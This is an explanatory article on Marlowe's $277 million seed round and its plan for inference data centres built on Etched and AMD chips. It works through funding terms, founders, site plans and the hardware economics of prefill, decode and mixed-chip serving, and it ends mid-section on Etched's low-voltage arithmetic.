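# Marlowe's $277 million seed round and its plan to run AI on chips not made by Nvidia

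## The funding round and the company

Marlowe is an American start-up that plans to build and operate data centres only to run finished AI models that answer requests. Two former Microsoft executives, Dan Lewis and Kutta Srinivasan, founded it in May 2026. On 23 November 2026, Marlowe announced $277 million in seed funding at a valuation of $1.15 billion, in a round led by the venture capital firm Accel (Stanciuc, *Marlowe raises a $277M seed*, 2026). Its first two sites will use chips from Etched, a young company that makes only chips, and from AMD, Nvidia's long-standing rival. Lewis and Srinivasan argue that a data centre designed for one kind of AI work, using whatever chips suit that work, can undercut a conventional cloud that runs on Nvidia hardware.

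Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust its billions of internal numbers until its output is good enough to release. Inference is running the trained model to answer a request. A developer trains each version of a model once, but the cost of inference grows with every question to a chatbot and every job given to a coding agent. Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Sellers of inference usually charge by the token, and Marlowe measures its plans in tokens per watt and per dollar.

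Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processor, or GPU, which was originally designed for video games. Nvidia's GPUs do a large part of the world's AI computing. A big model rarely fits on one chip, so manufacturers increasingly sell accelerators by the rack, a cabinet of linked chips that the buyer installs as one machine. Converge Digest described a rack from Tensordyne, another chip start-up, that holds 288 processors and draws about 120 kilowatts. That is about as much power as 100 American homes use on average.

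Most companies that need such machines rent them from the large general clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or from neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI computing. The Next Web, in *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation*, called neoclouds "GPU-focused". Marlowe hopes to differ with its planned "multi-silicon AI factories", data centres with chips from several makers. The term "multi-silicon" predates Marlowe, as Gimlet Labs was already selling a "multi-silicon inference cloud" in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Multichip inference cloud startup Gimlet Labs receives $80M* (2026).

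### The terms of the round

*Accel Leads a $277 Million Seed Round for Marlowe* (2026) has the longest list of funds, naming Accel, Bessemer, Altimeter, Atreides, Eclipse, Journey, Valor, Emergence Capital, Pitango and Neo. Several executives also invested their own money. Peddie's *Marlowe opens markets for AI processors* (2026) lists Uber's chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi, Aaron Levie of Box, former heads of LinkedIn and Expedia, and Henry Kravis, the co-founder of the investment firm KKR. Globes' *Susan brothers in next generation AI infrastructure venture* (2026) adds Assaf Rappaport of the security company Wiz, Nikesh Arora of Palo Alto Networks and the chief executive of Dropbox. How much each executive invested is not public.

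Some of the $277 million came from a smaller round before November, led by Eclipse, a venture firm with close ties to Marlowe. *Marlowe Raises $277 Million to Build AI Factories* (Faisal, 2026) and *Marlowe's $277M and the Multi-Silicon Bet on AI Inference* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) both include that round in the total, but neither gives its size. Accel and the other November investors therefore committed less than $277 million, but how much less is unknown.

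A seed round is normally the first money a start-up takes from outside investors. It is usually a few million dollars, which pays a handful of people while they find out whether their product works. Even a well-funded seed round in Marlowe's field can be far smaller than its $277 million. Infinity, which is trying to make AI software less dependent on Nvidia, raised $15 million, according to The Next Web's *This startup raised $15M to break Nvidia’s tightest grip on AI*, so Marlowe raised about eighteen times as much.

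In this part of the industry, "seed" has come to mean a company's first round, whatever its size, and Marlowe's is not the largest in AI. Unconventional AI, a chip start-up, raised $475 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos backs $475M seed round for chip startup Unconventional AI* (2025). A month later, SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026) described a company that sells services around a popular open-source program for inference and that its backers valued at $800 million.

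Marlowe has an obvious use for the money. Peddie reports that it will spend it on accelerators, networking equipment, data centre infrastructure and operations, as well as engineers. The company has about 30 employees, so the round comes to some $9 million per employee, very little of which can be for payroll. Investors have in effect paid for the first stage of a construction programme. *Accel Leads a $277 Million Seed Round for Marlowe* compares such seed rounds to growth financings, which normally pay to expand a business that already works, and warns that they raise the bar for the next round. That seems right here, because the next investors will have to decide whether Marlowe is worth more than $1.15 billion based on the record of one site, or perhaps two.

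It is unclear whether the $1.15 billion valuation is from before the investors' money goes in ("pre-money") or after ("post-money"). The two differ by the amount of new money and are easy to confuse. For example, Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Etched* gives the terms of Etched's July 2026 financing as $300 million at a $10 billion pre-money valuation, while SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the same deal at its post-money valuation of $10.3 billion.

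Coverage of Marlowe's round attaches neither label to its figure, so the investors' share can only be bracketed:

- If the $1.15 billion counts the new money, $277 million buys 277/1,150 of the company, or about 24%.
- If it does not, the company was worth $1.427 billion once the money was in, and the share is 277/1,427, or about 19%.

When news reports give a single valuation, it is usually the post-money one, so 24% is the better guess. Both calculations assume that every dollar bought shares at the November price. Eclipse and its partners invested earlier and probably paid less per share, so outside investors together probably hold somewhat more than these percentages.

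Either way, the investors' share is ordinary, since founders commonly sell about a fifth of a company in a seed round. Unconventional AI's backers got only a little over a tenth for their $475 million, if that valuation was also post-money. Marlowe differs from most seed-stage companies in the price its investors agreed to before it had opened a site.

### Founders, investors and advisers

Lewis, the chief executive, is best known for Convoy, a Seattle company that matched freight with truckers online. It reached a value of nearly $4 billion, according to GeekWire, and closed in 2023 during a slump in the freight market. Lewis then joined Microsoft as chief product officer for enterprise AI and rose to corporate vice president. His responsibilities there included Copilot Studio, a platform on which businesses build AI agents. When he left to start a company that had no public name yet, his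 LinkedIn profile described it as building "the supply chain for intelligence". The phrase recalls Convoy's business, but Marlowe needs far more capital because it has to buy its own hardware, while Convoy arranged shipments on trucks that other people owned.

Srinivasan, the chief technology officer, has the more relevant experience. According to Peddie, he worked on DirectX, Microsoft's graphics software for games, then at the game company Valve, on machine learning infrastructure at Facebook, and in a technical leadership post at LinkedIn, before returning to Microsoft as a corporate vice president and technical lead for AI infrastructure. Globes reports that he ran Microsoft's AI infrastructure division, which would be a bigger job. Faisal and Nexithon Technologies also call him a "technical lead", which is probably the safer description.

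Nexithon Technologies sees the round as a bet on a team that has delivered infrastructure before. That description fits Srinivasan better than Lewis, who worked on products at Microsoft. But Srinivasan did that work at a company with its own data centres, its own power contracts and one of the best credit ratings in the world, and Marlowe starts without any of these.

There are two compatible accounts of where the idea came from. In the first, Microsoft was short of chips. Lewis recalls that "we were always oversold, effectively sold out", and Microsoft constantly moved chips from one team to another, according to a Bloomberg story that InternetUA summarised in *Колишні топменеджери Microsoft залучили $277 млн на стартап Marlowe* (2026). In the second, which Peddie tells, Microsoft's engineers spent their effort on making software run well on Nvidia's GPUs, while parts of the company's fleet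 of other processors stood underused. Together, the accounts describe a company that was short of computing power while some of its processors had too little to do, and Marlowe means to fill that gap. Both accounts rest on the founders' own recollections.

The rest of the leadership comes from the investors' side. Lior Susan, who founded and runs Eclipse, is Marlowe's executive chairman. His brother Ido Susan sits on the board and, according to Globes, is active in operations. Globes and Faisal write that Lewis and Srinivasan started the company in collaboration with the two brothers and Chris Ré, an AI researcher at Stanford University. Nexithon Technologies describes Ré only as an adviser.

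Lior Susan chairs Marlowe and also heads Eclipse, a fund that owns part of it, so a price set by Eclipse alone would have been weak evidence of what other investors thought the company was worth. Accel led the November round, and Eclipse took part alongside several other funds. The $1.15 billion valuation is therefore better evidence than an insiders' round would have provided, but it reflects only what investors would pay in a year when they were paying a lot for companies connected to inference.

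Ido Susan, a Marlowe director, founded and runs DriveNets, an Israeli networking company, and Marlowe is about to spend heavily on networks. In November 2026 DriveNets announced that a customer, Bentaus, had installed its AI Fabric product as the back-end network, which links accelerators to each other, in a new cluster of AMD GPUs. Marlowe will need a back-end network for its own AMD site. Reports of the funding round do not name DriveNets as a supplier. If it becomes one, Susan would be on both sides of the contract. That is common enough among start-ups with well-connected boards, but a customer or a later investor would want to know about it.

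### The planned sites and their customers

Marlowe, like the rest of the industry, gives the size of its sites in megawatts. The number of chips at a site changes with each generation of hardware, while the electricity supply stays roughly fixed, limits what the site can run, and is often the hardest thing to get. Globes reports that each of Marlowe's planned data centres will have several tens of megawatts. One megawatt is enough for about eight racks like Tensordyne's, so a 30-megawatt site could power at most 250 of them, or 72,000 processors, and fewer in practice because cooling also uses power. The racks Marlowe has chosen draw different amounts, but a site of this size would hold hundreds of them. The largest AI campuses now in planning are more than ten times bigger.

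| Site | Chips | Due | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Etched | December 2026 | Mainly a large AI coding company, not named |
| Second (larger) | AMD, in its Helios racks | Second quarter of 2027 | Not disclosed |
| Third | Not disclosed | No date given | Not disclosed; letter of intent only |

The first site had a tight schedule. Marlowe announced it on 23 November for the following month, while Bloomberg, as cited by InternetUA, gave the date as the end of the year. On 1 December Peddie still described both the Etched and the AMD installations as plans. Srinivasan expects the Etched site to be among the first anywhere to put that company's machines into production, so Marlowe cannot learn much from earlier buyers' mistakes. Nexithon Technologies points out that if the Etched site slips, the AMD site "inherits the credibility problem".

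AMD has publicly committed to supplying the second site. Vamsi Boppana, who runs its AI business, has said that AMD will deploy its new Helios system with Marlowe in 2027. His praise for Marlowe as a partner is weaker evidence, since AMD stands to make the sale. The third site is the least certain because it depends on a letter of intent, which records that two parties mean to reach an agreement but usually doesn't require either of them to build or pay for anything.

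Three customers have signed agreements. Marlowe has not named them or said how much computing capacity each will take. The capacity matters more than the names, because three contracts could fill a whole site or only a small part of it. The AI coding company is presumably one of the three. If it takes most of the first site, Marlowe will begin with a single customer providing most of its income. That is a commercial risk, but it would let engineers tune the site much more closely to that customer's workload than they could for many customers.

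Reports differ on how much Marlowe will do itself. Faisal writes that it designs, builds and operates the sites. InternetUA, citing Bloomberg, reports that Marlowe will open data centres with partners and help customers finance their infrastructure. Both could be true if, say, a partner owns the building and Marlowe fits it out and runs it, a common arrangement in the industry. The founders say they plan to prove the approach at these first sites and then raise money for more capacity one site at a time, according to *Accel Leads a $277 Million Seed Round for Marlowe*.

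Headlines about the round presented Marlowe as a company that runs AI on chips other than Nvidia's. That is accurate for its first two sites but too broad for the company as a whole, which has not ruled out Nvidia chips at later sites, as both Globes and Peddie note. Stanciuc's article has such a headline, but its text describes a mix of chips "rather than Nvidia alone". Keeping Nvidia as an option follows from Marlowe's own reasoning that each kind of work should go to the chip that does it most cheaply, since for some work that may well be an Nvidia chip.

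Broadcom's role in the plan is less clear. Nexithon Technologies first lists it with Etched and AMD as a source of chips, and later as a networking partner. It could be either, since Broadcom sells the switch chips that direct traffic inside data centres and also helps large customers, including Google, design their own accelerators. On present evidence, it is much more likely to be a networking partner, which leaves Marlowe with two suppliers of accelerators, Etched and AMD. Peddie, Globes and Stanciuc all name those two as the suppliers for the first sites and leave out Broadcom, and Nexithon could easily have included Broadcom in a loose list of chip suppliers because it makes switch chips.

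## Why different AI tasks suit different chips

Having two suppliers helps Marlowe only if Etched's and AMD's machines are each cheaper than the other's, or than Nvidia's, for some part of the work. The plan therefore assumes that no single chip is best for every AI task. That assumption is sound as far as the hardware goes, and simple arithmetic shows why. The savings from a mixed fleet are harder to estimate because they depend on the task and on how well a fleet of identical chips would have done the same job.

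### Prefill and decode

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training. To process one token, a chip multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the token and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per weight. A "dense" model uses every weight for every token, so one with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations per token. The chip must fetch the weights from memory before it can do this arithmetic.

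A request has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to every token. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to fetch all the weights again for each one.

Suppose a dense model has 100 billion weights stored at one byte each, or 100 gigabytes in all. It runs on a chip that can read 8 terabytes from memory and do 5,000 trillion operations each second, about as fast as Nvidia's B200 GPU.

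- Reading all the weights once takes 100 GB ÷ 8,000 GB per second = 12.5 milliseconds.
- The arithmetic for one token takes 200 billion ÷ 5 thousand trillion per second = 0.04 milliseconds.

Memory speed limits decode. A single user gets one token every 12.5 milliseconds, or 80 tokens a second, and the chip's arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. Arithmetic limits prefill, because a prompt of 8,000 tokens needs 320 milliseconds of arithmetic but the chip reads the weights only once.

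Hardware measurements and a simulation show the same imbalance. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured prefill on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, and found that a prompt of about 4,000 tokens left about 97% of the chip's memory speed unused. *Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) studied decode using a computer model of inference systems, calibrated against published measurements. In the simulation, doubling the memory speed cut the time per output token by 39% to 49%, while doubling the arithmetic speed cut it by at most 1.8%.

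The usual remedy is batching, which means serving many users in the same pass through the model. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone, so each additional user adds 0.04 milliseconds of arithmetic but no extra reading of weights. The arithmetic takes as long as the reading when the batch reaches about 312 users (12.5 ÷ 0.04). The chip then produces about 25,000 tokens a second, and each user still gets 80.

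Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a "mixture-of-experts" model, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. Different users' tokens need different weights, so the chip still has to read nearly all of them for a large batch, but it does much less arithmetic per token. The same calculation then gives a batch size of about 5,700, instead of 312 for a dense model.

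The calculation so far leaves out each user's own stored text. On these figures alone, a GPU with enough users would be efficient at both stages, and the case for specialised chips would be weak.

### What the stored context adds

To write the next token, a model has to take account of everything earlier in the conversation. For each token, every layer of the model computes a "key", which the model uses to calculate how relevant that token is to later ones, and a "value", the information it contributes. These don't change afterwards, so the chip stores them in a key-value cache, which saves the model from processing the whole text again for each new token. The chip has to read the cache at every step of decode, and one user's cache is generally no use for anyone else in the batch.

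Wei and colleagues put the cache of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, at about 1 GB for 8,000 tokens when each number takes one byte. The model in the example is three times as large, so 2 GB is a reasonable guess. Reading 2 GB takes 0.25 milliseconds, six times as long as the user's share of the arithmetic. Each extra user therefore adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so arithmetic doesn't become the limit at any batch size. This is true once each user's cache exceeds 0.32 GB, at about 1,300 tokens.

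The cache also takes up room. If the chip has 192 GB of memory, the weights leave 92 GB for everyone's caches.

| Text per user (tokens) | Cache per user | Users that fit | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole chip | Share of arithmetic used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 GB | 368 | 42 | 15,300 | 61% |
| 8,000 | 2 GB | 46 | 42 | 1,900 | 8% |
| 32,000 | 8 GB | 11 | 43 | 470 | 2% |
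| 128,000 | 32 GB | 2 | 49 | 98 | 0.4% |

The same chip running the same model produces over 150 times as many tokens in short conversations as in very long ones. Linking chips helps somewhat, because two chips that share one copy of the weights have room for 142 users with 8,000 tokens each, compared with 92 if each chip holds its own copy. This is one reason manufacturers sell accelerators by the rack.

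Batching does not solve the problem that the cache poses for GPUs. *SHIP*, an account of the chip company Groq's inference service by Bitar, Vellora Vayalapra and colleagues, calculates that for each byte of cache read, Llama 3.3 70B does 8 arithmetic operations, Qwen3-235B does 16 and DeepSeek-V3 does 128, whatever the batch size. The chip in the example would need 625 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy.

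Model designers can change these figures considerably. The four designs that Hadidi tested, all meant to represent future models, store between 23 and 209 kilobytes per token, compared with 250 in the example. With the smallest cache, the example chip could hold about ten times as many users. Very long texts are also less common than the attention they get suggests. In samples from Groq's cloud, 92% of requests to a reasoning model and 97% of requests to a non-reasoning model used fewer than about 8,000 tokens. However, one user with 128,000 tokens takes up as much memory as 16 users with 8,000 each.

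### A voice assistant, a coding agent and a long document

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that inference is no longer one kind of work. In *Investing in Gimlet*, which explains why the firm backed a company that mixes chips, Raghuram, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that a voice assistant depends on quick responses, while a coding agent has to balance speed, volume and cost. We can check this with numbers for the chip in the example.

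A voice assistant has only perhaps 1,000 tokens of text to hold, so prefill takes just 40 milliseconds. People speak at about three or four tokens a second, and even a full GPU gives each user 42, so it is more than fast enough once the assistant has started talking. But if the model reasoned for 500 tokens before speaking, the user would wait through 12 seconds of silence on a full GPU, and 6 seconds even with the GPU to themselves. To shorten that wait, the operator needs much faster memory or a smaller model, since more arithmetic capacity would not help.

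A coding agent might read a context of 32,000 tokens and write an answer of 500. Prefill then takes 1.3 seconds of the chip's time, and decode takes about 1.1 seconds per user when 11 users share the chip. But an agent calls the model repeatedly with almost the same text, so an operator that keeps the old cache can skip most of the prefill. Bitar and colleagues cite reports that coding assistants and similar agents can reuse more than 90% of their prompts. At 90%, prefill drops to 0.13 seconds and decode accounts for nearly all the work. The operator then has to store 8 GB of cache for each agent while the agent waits for a test to finish or a file to load.

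Most of the work in summarising a long document is prefill. Reading 100,000 tokens takes at least 4 seconds of arithmetic, and more in practice, because comparing that many tokens with each other adds many operations. Writing a 200-token summary adds about 1.5 seconds of chip time if three such jobs share the chip. A chip with plenty of arithmetic capacity and cheap, fairly slow memory would do most of this job just as well.

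The three tasks favour different hardware, but a task's name is a poor guide to which chip suits it. A coding agent with a good cache mainly does decode, but without one, prefill matters as much as decode and a different chip may be better. Marlowe's first site will mainly serve an AI coding company, so the choice of chip may depend more on how much text that customer's agents can reuse than on the fact that they write code.

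### Large memory and fast memory

Most AI accelerators keep weights and caches in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Wei and colleagues report that accelerators with HBM typically hold 80 to 192 GB and read 2 to 8 terabytes a second. Hadidi reports that Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU holds 288 GB and reads about 19 terabytes a second.

Wei and colleagues estimate that HBM costs about $15 per gigabyte, three times as much as GDDR, the ordinary graphics memory. They also estimate that HBM's share of an accelerator's manufacturing cost rose from 18% for the A100 to 45% for the B200. A buyer who uses a B200 only for prefill pays for memory speed that prefill hardly uses.

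A few companies instead use SRAM, a type of memory inside the processor. It is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon, so each chip holds very little. Hadidi lists a tray of eight Groq chips with 4 GB of SRAM, which can be read at 1,200 terabytes a second. That is more than 60 times the speed of a Rubin GPU's memory, with 1/72 of the capacity.

The 100 GB model in the example would fill 24 of these trays, which draw an estimated 72 kilowatts, before adding any user's cache. One Rubin GPU holds the same weights at about 1.8 kilowatts, with most of its memory left over. But the Rubin takes about 5 milliseconds to read the weights for one token. The 24 trays would take less than a tenth of a millisecond, even if they worked one after another, plus the time to pass data between chips. So SRAM suits an operator that can charge for speed and has enough users to keep a very large machine busy.

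By Groq's own figures, 72 of its first-generation chips in one configuration hold a single layer of Qwen3-235B, plus the caches of 1,380 users with about 4,000 tokens each. The model has 94 layers, so the whole model would need nearly 6,800 chips, or about five per user. Bitar and colleagues also compared a Groq system with a server of eight Nvidia B200s. The Groq system maintained its output when prompts were more than eight times as long as answers. With relatively longer answers, it did well only at contexts of less than about 4,000 tokens. That makes it a poor fit for an agent that writes a lot while keeping a long history in memory. Bitar and colleagues are former Groq engineers who wrote the paper after moving to Nvidia, which now sells Groq chips alongside its own GPUs, so they had no obvious reason to understate or exaggerate this weakness.

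Some companies are trying to combine both kinds of memory in one machine. The research firm Sacra reports that MatX, another chip start-up, keeps the weights in SRAM and the cache in HBM. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) promises systems that lead in speed, cost and power use for both prefill and decode. Tensordyne says its system makes "bolted-together systems that require multiple racks" unnecessary. If these companies are right, operators will have less reason to divide one request between chips, but they could still have good reason to choose different chips for different customers.

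### Three meanings of "multi-silicon"

Companies use "multi-silicon" for three quite different arrangements:

- **One kind per site.** The operator uses several kinds of chip, but each data centre has only one. The operator chooses the chip when it plans the building and signs up customers whose work fits.
- **Routing.** The operator has several kinds of chip running, and software sends each request to one of them. The whole request stays on that kind of chip.
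- **Splitting.** Several kinds of chip work on the same request. One might do prefill and another decode, or they might divide up the work within each step.

Marlowe has described using one kind of chip per site and routing requests between sites, but is not known to have described splitting. Its first site will have Etched hardware and its second will have AMD hardware. Peddie reports that Marlowe's software will direct requests in real time according to the model's design and numerical precision, memory needs, context length and the required speed. Judging by the example above, those are the right variables, and they are more useful than the categories "coding agents" and "voice assistants" in Stanciuc's account of the plan.

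With one kind of chip per site, routing means sending requests between buildings. That is easy enough, since a request is only text and a short network delay hardly matters. But Marlowe will have only one kind of chip until the AMD site opens, so it can't route requests between different kinds before then.

Splitting is more demanding because the cache has to move. Wei and colleagues calculate that 2 GB of cache takes 100 to 200 milliseconds to cross a 100-gigabit network if the system sends it in one piece after prefill. A split between prefill and decode needs this transfer only once per request, so the two stages can be in different data centres, as *PDD* (2026) proposes. Finer splits pass data back and forth for every token, so the chips need to be close together.

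### Gimlet Labs

Gimlet Labs, a San Francisco company, is the best-known seller of software that splits AI work across different chips. Its co-founder Natalie Serrino explained the method to Sekar and Lyons in *Gimlet's Cross-Vendor Inference Cloud*. The customer supplies a model or a whole agent, usually written in PyTorch, a common programming framework for AI. Gimlet's software traces the program and turns it into a graph of operations. It then looks for good places to cut the graph, because every cut means moving data, and translates each piece with the chip maker's own tools. Gimlet also connects racks from different vendors and ordinary processors (CPUs) on one fast network. An agent can then run a search or a test on the CPUs instead of sending instructions back to the user's laptop.

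Gimlet's most concrete result uses speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks all of them in one pass. Checking resembles a short prefill, because the chip reads the weights once for several tokens. The draft model still generates one token at a time, but it is small enough to fit in fast memory. Gimlet ran the draft model on a Corsair card from the chip company d-Matrix and the checking on Nvidia B200s. The large model was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, and the test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. This setup improved the trade-off between total output and speed for each user by about four times compared with using GPUs for both jobs.

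The gain is large, but the task suits the method well and the result comes from the company's own demonstration. A buyer would want to know the price and power use of the added cards before concluding that the setup is cheaper.

Gimlet's general claims go further. In March 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that Gimlet claimed three to ten times more speed for the same cost and power, and Raghuram and colleagues cite gains of "up to 10X". Gimlet's chief executive, Zain Asgar, has said existing hardware generally runs at 15% to 30% efficiency. Raising that to 100% would increase output 3.3 to 6.7 times, so a tenfold gain would also need chips better suited to the work. Such a gain may be possible for some models, but the d-Matrix result is a better guide to what a customer could expect in a favourable case.

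The idea has attracted investors and customers. DataCenterNews reports that Gimlet's total funding reached $392 million after its September 2026 round, and Pulse 2.0's *Gimlet Labs Raises $300 Million Series B Led By Andreessen Horowitz* gives a valuation of $3 billion. According to SiliconANGLE, Gimlet reports billions of dollars in customer orders and plans to add several hundred megawatts. Marlowe plans sites of several tens of megawatts each, so it is entering a market where a company with a related idea is already much larger.

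The two companies also share an investor. Eclipse, whose founder chairs Marlowe, took part in Gimlet's $80 million round in March. Gimlet runs its own cloud and also sells its software to other data centre operators, so Marlowe could in principle become a customer instead of a rival, though neither company has announced such a deal.

Gimlet also told Sekar and Lyons that few neoclouds mix chips because most of them gave a chip vendor a significant stake in exchange for supply, on terms that keep them from buying elsewhere. Gimlet competes with these companies, but if its account is right, Marlowe has some freedom that they lack, since none of its named investors makes chips.

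### What tests of mixed hardware have found

The clearest measurements come from Wei and colleagues, who built a small mixed system called HMA-Serve. It used four accelerators from the chip company Tenstorrent for prefill and one Nvidia A100 for decode. The Tenstorrent accelerators use cheap GDDR memory and cost about $1,300 each. The researchers compared this system with two A100s, one for each stage, on four Qwen3 models. They measured goodput, defined here as the highest request rate at which at least 90% of requests met limits on both the wait for the first token and the time per token after that.

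| Model and typical request | Goodput against two A100s | Goodput per dollar of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, short chats | about 0.5 times | 0.8 times |
| 8 billion, medium chats | 2.3 times | 3.5 times |
| 14 billion, long questions | 3.2 times | 4.8 times |
| 32 billion, article summaries | 1.85 times | 3.0 times |

The mixed system won clearly on the three larger models. It lost on the smallest because one A100 could process a 512-token prompt faster than the Tenstorrent chips. The result depends on prompt length, as expected from the worked example.

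Wei and colleagues also compared splitting with routing. For routing, they used the same five chips and sent each whole request to either the A100 or the Tenstorrent group, in whatever proportion worked best. Splitting did 1.2 to 5.7 times as well per dollar of hardware. This is a concern for Marlowe, whose announced plan is to route. However, the Tenstorrent chips' memory is too slow for them to be much good at decode, which put any method that gave them whole requests at a disadvantage. Routing should lose less with two kinds of chip that can each handle both stages.

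The 4.8-times figure may also not hold at a commercial site for other reasons. The A100 dates from 2020, and the cost comparison includes the price of the chips but not their electricity. The researchers also turned off the reuse of earlier prompts in every system. Reuse removes much of the prefill in a coding agent's work, and the cheap chips' advantage came from prefill.

A cross-vendor system also takes a lot of engineering. Tenstorrent and Nvidia chips store numbers in different formats and in a different order, so HMA-Serve has to convert each cache as it moves between them. A simple conversion took 72 milliseconds per request. The researchers cut that to about 1.5 milliseconds by writing a special kernel, a small program for one operation on one kind of chip.

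*HAWK* (2026) describes a system that assigns the stages differently, with GPUs for prefill and neural processing units, chips designed only for AI, for decode. The neural processing units roughly matched the GPUs' decode speed and used less power. Which stage a GPU should handle therefore depends on what other chips are available and at what price.

A chip can be worth adding to a fleet even if it is slower at both prefill and decode. In the benchmarks in *PDD*, one vendor's chip reached 57% of a baseline chip's speed in prefill and 39% in decode, while another vendor's reached 42% and 56%. Suppose a job takes the baseline chip equally long in each stage. The two slower chips together would do 94% as much work as one baseline chip if each handled both stages, but 113% if the first did only prefill and the second only decode. Specialising would therefore increase their output by about a fifth,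 not counting the time needed to move the cache between them. This estimate is rough because the benchmarks used a different model for each chip, but these two chips are a more typical pair than a $1,300 card and an A100.

Studies disagree about whether to split decode as well, so that one group of chips reads the caches and another does most of the work with weights. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) simulates AI agents and finds that separating prefill from decode raises output by up to 75% over conventional serving on current GPUs. It also finds that the finer split gives the most consistent gains across models, assuming operators can get custom chips for it. Hadidi compared the finer split with a plain prefill-decode split under the same power limit and found no reliable advantage. With one kind of chip throughout, useful output per kilowatt changed by between −10% and +8%, about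 the margin of error. Allowing a different kind of chip for each job made little difference.

Hadidi's result deserves some weight because he tuned both designs, letting each rearrange the same number of GPUs. His model then showed a loss of 6% from the finer split, where an earlier test had measured a gain of 35% to 45%. Hadidi wrote the paper in his own time while working at d-Matrix and another hardware company, and a d-Matrix employee has no obvious motive to argue against specialised chips. But his result is a calculation, and ByteDance already runs the finer split on nearly 10,000 GPUs.

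### The case for keeping one kind of chip

Even if prefill and decode have different compute and memory needs, there is a case for using identical GPUs, because any of them can switch to whichever work is busier. Suppose an operator has two kinds of work that each need 50 racks on average, with demand varying independently by a standard deviation of 10 racks, and wants enough capacity to cover two standard deviations above the average. Separate fleets need 70 racks each, or 140 in total. A shared fleet needs about 128, because the two kinds of work rarely peak together. Separate fleets therefore need about 9% more hardware.

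In this example, specialised chips would have to be at least 9% more cost-effective to be worthwhile. Wei and colleagues' gains for the larger models are well above that threshold, and the one-fifth gain from the *PDD* figures also exceeds it, though by less. The threshold is higher when demand varies more or when the fleets are small. Bitar and colleagues report that the ratio of prompt tokens to answer tokens in Groq's cloud changes constantly, which is awkward for an operator that has bought separate chips for each stage.

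Mixed halls are also harder to build. Raghuram and colleagues, who are investors in the idea, acknowledge that Cerebras and Nvidia systems need cooling water at different temperatures and that different racks need different networks and power supplies. Marlowe avoids most of these problems by putting only one kind of chip in its first two sites, but this means the sites can't split a request between them.

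The most serious worry is that models change faster than data centers. If a model designer shrinks the cache or spreads the weights over more experts, a chip that was ideal last year can become mediocre. Hadidi estimated the loss by committing to the hardware early and then changing the models and other conditions. The median loss was 36% of useful output, but it fell to 9% when the operator could rearrange the same hardware, for example by moving chips from prefill to decode.

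A good part of the risk therefore comes from rigid arrangements rather than the chips themselves, so strong software can reduce it. A fleet of 250 identical GPU racks also carries this risk, but GPUs can be switched to a wider range of other work. Marlowe is most exposed in the months before its AMD site opens. If the coding company at the first site switched to a model that ran poorly on Etched's hardware, Marlowe could retune its racks, but it would have no other chips to move the work to.

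## The Etched and AMD racks chosen for the first sites

How serious that risk is depends on which models Etched's hardware can run, and the company's plans for this have changed a great deal. Gavin Uberti, Rob Wachen and Chris Zhu started Etched in 2022 as Harvard students. *Etched* (Hamid, 2026) describes their original bet that transformers would become the dominant design for AI models and that purpose-built hardware could run them more efficiently. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers or close relatives. In 2024 Etched announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers. The company claimed that a Sohu server would produce over 500,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, compared with 23,000 for a server of Nvidia H100s.

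Some coverage still describes Etched's product as the transformer design cast directly into silicon, including the June 2026 headline of *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip* (Schilling, 2026). That is almost certainly out of date. Etched (2026) reported in August that its machines were already running mixture-of-experts models and designs that are not transformers. Sequoia Capital names one of these, Mamba, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a cache that grows with it. *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) also describes a switch from model-specific chips to ones that support many designs.

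These accounts mostly come from Etched and its investors, but a chip with the transformer hardwired into it could not run Mamba efficiently, if at all. Neither of Etched's main 2026 announcements mentions Sohu. The racks Marlowe is buying are therefore a later and broader design, and the 500,000-token claim does not indicate how fast they are.

Etched still restricts the chip to inference. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that leaving out training circuits either saves power or makes room for more inference circuits. Etched uses this freedom in two ways, one for arithmetic and the other for memory.

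### Arithmetic at less than half the voltage

Etched runs its arithmetic circuits at under half the voltage of most AI chips, a technique it calls "low voltage inference". A chip calculates by charging and discharging billions of tiny circuits. Each cycle uses roughly C × V² of energy, where C is the circuit's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Halving the voltage therefore cuts the energy per operation to about a quarter.

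Other chip makers use higher voltages because transistors switch more slowly at low ones, so each circuit does less work in a given time. Etched has not published its clock speeds, but suppose, as an illustration, that halving the voltage cuts the speed to a third.

- One low-voltage circuit does 1/3 of the work at 1/4 of the energy per operation, so it draws 1/12 of the power.
- Three of them match the original circuit's output at a quarter of its power, but take up three times the area.
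- Twelve of them use as much power as the original circuit and do four times the work, on twelve times the area.

Running at low voltage therefore saves electricity but takes more silicon. That suits Marlowe, because power is its scarce resource. According to Sequoia Capital, however, Etched's chip already fills the largest area that TSMC, its Taiwanese manufacturer, can print in one exposure, so the extra silicon has to fit within that area. Leaving out training circuits frees some space. Deutscher notes that Etched has not disclosed how its arithmetic circuits work, so outsiders cannot tell how it found the rest.

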